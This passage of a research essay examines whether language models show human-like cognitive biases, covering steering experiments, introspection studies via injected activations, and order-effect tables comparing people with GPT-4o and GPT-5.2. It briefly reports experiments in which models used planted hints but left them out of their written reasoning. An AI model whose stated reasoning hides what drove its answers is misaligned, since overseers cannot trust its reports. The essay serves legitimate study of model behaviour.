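In a first attempt to find v, a simple classifier told the two kinds of prompt apart from the activations with over 99 per cent accuracy. But only one kind contained an instruction to think carefully, and the classifier had learned to detect that instruction. Huang and colleagues then gave both kinds similar instructions, one stating, for example, that earlier cases are a reliable guide and the other that they are not. Accuracy was still 97.8 per cent on average. However, the classifier may now be detecting advice to trust a shortcut rather than the use of one. The evidence would be stronger if v predicted which answers are biased when the prompts contain no advice.

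The controls weaken the result further. Subtracting random directions, or directions at right angles to v, also reduced bias, and v was only 1.6 per cent better. A direction found for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disrupting the model's behaviour in general, including its biased answers. Qwen's performance on ordinary tasks fell by 19.0 percentage points when the experimenters steered it against judgement biases, though Llama's hardly changed.

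Huang and colleagues also report that steering reduced bias at similar rates in both models, even though the directions in the two models were almost unrelated (average cosine 0.01). They take this as a sign of shared functional organisation. But separately trained networks don't share a coordinate system, so we should expect a cosine near zero whatever the directions do, and stronger disturbance could reduce bias at similar rates in both models.

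Steering would strongly support the functional reading if one direction removed an order effect in several tasks without reducing accuracy or affecting unrelated biases, random directions of the same size did not remove it, and adding the direction created the effect where there had been none. Supporting the mechanistic reading would also require showing that the direction belongs to a process with the same steps as the human one. Huang and colleagues do not claim this. They do state that models have no minds, but their experiments do not test that either. The benchmark does not include confirmation bias.

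### A model's statements about its own biases

A chatbot's own statements about its biases are weak evidence of whether it has them. It may write that it has confirmation bias because it learned from people, or that it cannot have any because it holds no beliefs. Both claims are common in text about AI, so it could produce either one without any access to how it weighs evidence.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes helps to cause it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria. The report must describe the state correctly and depend causally on it. The influence must stay inside the model, so inferring the state from earlier output doesn't count. And the report must come from a representation of the state itself rather than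 a direct translation of the state into words. If a model reports a position bias because its context shows that it picked the first option five times in a row, the report may be correct, but it isn't introspection by these criteria, because anyone could infer the same bias from the transcript.

Some models meet at least part of this standard in special conditions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model identified the concept, even though it was not in the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested. The injected patterns stood for concepts such as text in capital letters, but a tendency to favour the first document may be much harder to report.

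A model's report about itself can be almost worthless as evidence or fairly informative, depending on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. A "no" was therefore almost as likely after an injection (99.7 per cent) as without one (99.8 per cent), so it hardly counts against an injection. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 per cent after an injection but only to about 0.8 per cent without one, which made a "yes" about 50 times as likely if there had been an injection.

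A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews experiments in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but usually did not mention them in their reasoning. Reasoning that does not mention the order of the documents is therefore poor evidence that order had no effect.

An experimenter could test whether a model's statements about its own bias are accurate by strengthening or weakening a measured order effect inside the model and asking about it each time, without showing the model its earlier answers. If the model's reports changed with the effect, they would be evidence about its disposition, but they still wouldn't show that anything felt like a bias to the model.

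### Recency in the table

The first tests of GPT-4o's guilt ratings support the behavioural reading for judgements of this kind. The order effect persisted through all the changes of instructions, and the pattern of ratings was nearly identical when the experimenters made the model's answers less random. The effect in GPT-5.2 was also statistically clear, but much smaller. If the effect vanished or reversed when someone reworded the cases themselves, it would be an artefact of these six texts.

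In Hogarth and Einhorn's theory, people's order effects depend on whether they judge step by step or once at the end, so a test of the functional reading needs to check whether a model's order effects change in the same way, not only whether it favours later evidence. An experimenter could give one model new sets of evidence about crimes, illnesses and investments, and ask for a judgement after each piece or only at the end. The functional reading would gain support if the model gave later evidence more weight on every topic when it judged step by step. It would fail for that model if the direction of the effect depended on the topic or the wording.

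Bessis and colleagues ran part of this test. In half the trials, the model or person also gave a rating after the first part of the case. The table shows the order effects, calculated from the average ratings. The last two columns show how much the extra rating changed the final one.

| | Order effect with one rating | Order effect with two ratings | Change when incriminating part came first | Change when incriminating part came last |
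|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

The order effect was larger with two ratings in all three rows, as the theory predicts. But in people the extra rating moved the final one towards whichever part came last, while in GPT-4o it raised the final rating in both orders. GPT-5.2 was between the two. Measuring only the order effect would have missed this difference and made GPT-4o's behaviour look close to people's. The difference is evidence against a shared process in GPT-4o, but it isn't strong, because the experiment did not establish that the extra rating changed the order effect by different amounts in people and models.

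A better test of the mechanistic reading would copy the experiment with amnesic patients, which manipulated delay. Arithmetic after a list removed the advantage of the last words, and adding arithmetic between the words restored it. For a model, unrelated text could replace the arithmetic. If the model's recency effect disappeared and returned in the same conditions, that would favour a process like the ratio rule, which depends on relative distance. If only the total amount of text after an item mattered, the process would differ from the one Talmi and colleagues proposed for people. None of these results would show that the model's own experience of the past produces the effect, as the mentalistic reading requires.

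### Confirmation bias in the table

For confirmation bias, a test must also establish that there is a prior view and whose it is.

| Reading | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model favours evidence for a stated hypothesis in new and reworded problems, more than a suitable baseline | The pattern disappears with new wording, or random choices produce as much of it |
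| Functional | The model favours its own hypothesis over an inserted one with equal support, both in seeking and in weighing evidence | It treats any hypothesis in the prompt alike, or seeking and weighing change independently |
| Mechanistic | The model neglects the same alternatives as people on the same problems, and more so under comparable load | It represents the alternatives correctly and the error arises elsewhere |
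| Mentalistic | A state that meets the standards for belief produces the bias | No such state exists, or changing it leaves the bias intact |

The number game supports the behavioural reading for most of the models tested. It does not settle the functional reading, because a model might just give examples of whatever rule appeared last. Gemma 3's response to advice counts against the functional reading for that model. It held on to answers it could see were its own, but contrary advice influenced it too much.

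People tend to neglect how probable the evidence would be if their hypothesis were false. The mechanistic test for the same error in a language model requires finding where the model represents this probability. If the representation were weak or missing whenever the model overrated evidence, and strengthening it corrected the model's answers, the error would arise in a similar way to the human one. If the representation were accurate but a later stage favoured words already in the context, the error would have a different cause, even if the wrong answers were the same.

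Experiments can partly settle whether a model believes a hypothesis. On Dennett's account, tests that vary the wording and the task can decide the question. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also require evidence about the model's internal states, which interventions can provide. Researchers could change the state that represents a hypothesis and check whether the model's search, its weighing of evidence and its advice to users all change as well.

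### Experience

On some versions of the mentalistic reading, confirmation bias includes discomfort when evidence contradicts a belief, and recency bias includes a sense that recent events are vivid or close. No behavioural test can establish whether a model has such experiences, because a system without them could give the same answers, for example by predicting what an uncomfortable person would write.

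Behaviour cannot prove the absence of experience either. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour options associated with themselves, and that identifying with a particular model causes the preference. The paper correctly adds that none of this implies sentience. It also states that language models cannot experience dissonance or the drive to protect an identity as people do. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from experiments on which options the models prefer.

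Researchers might look inside a model and find a state that arises whenever evidence contradicts the model's answer, and that makes the model reject the evidence. This would show that the state does some of what discomfort does in people. Whether the state also feels like discomfort can't be settled by looking inside the model alone, because theories of consciousness disagree about which physical or computational processes give rise to experience.
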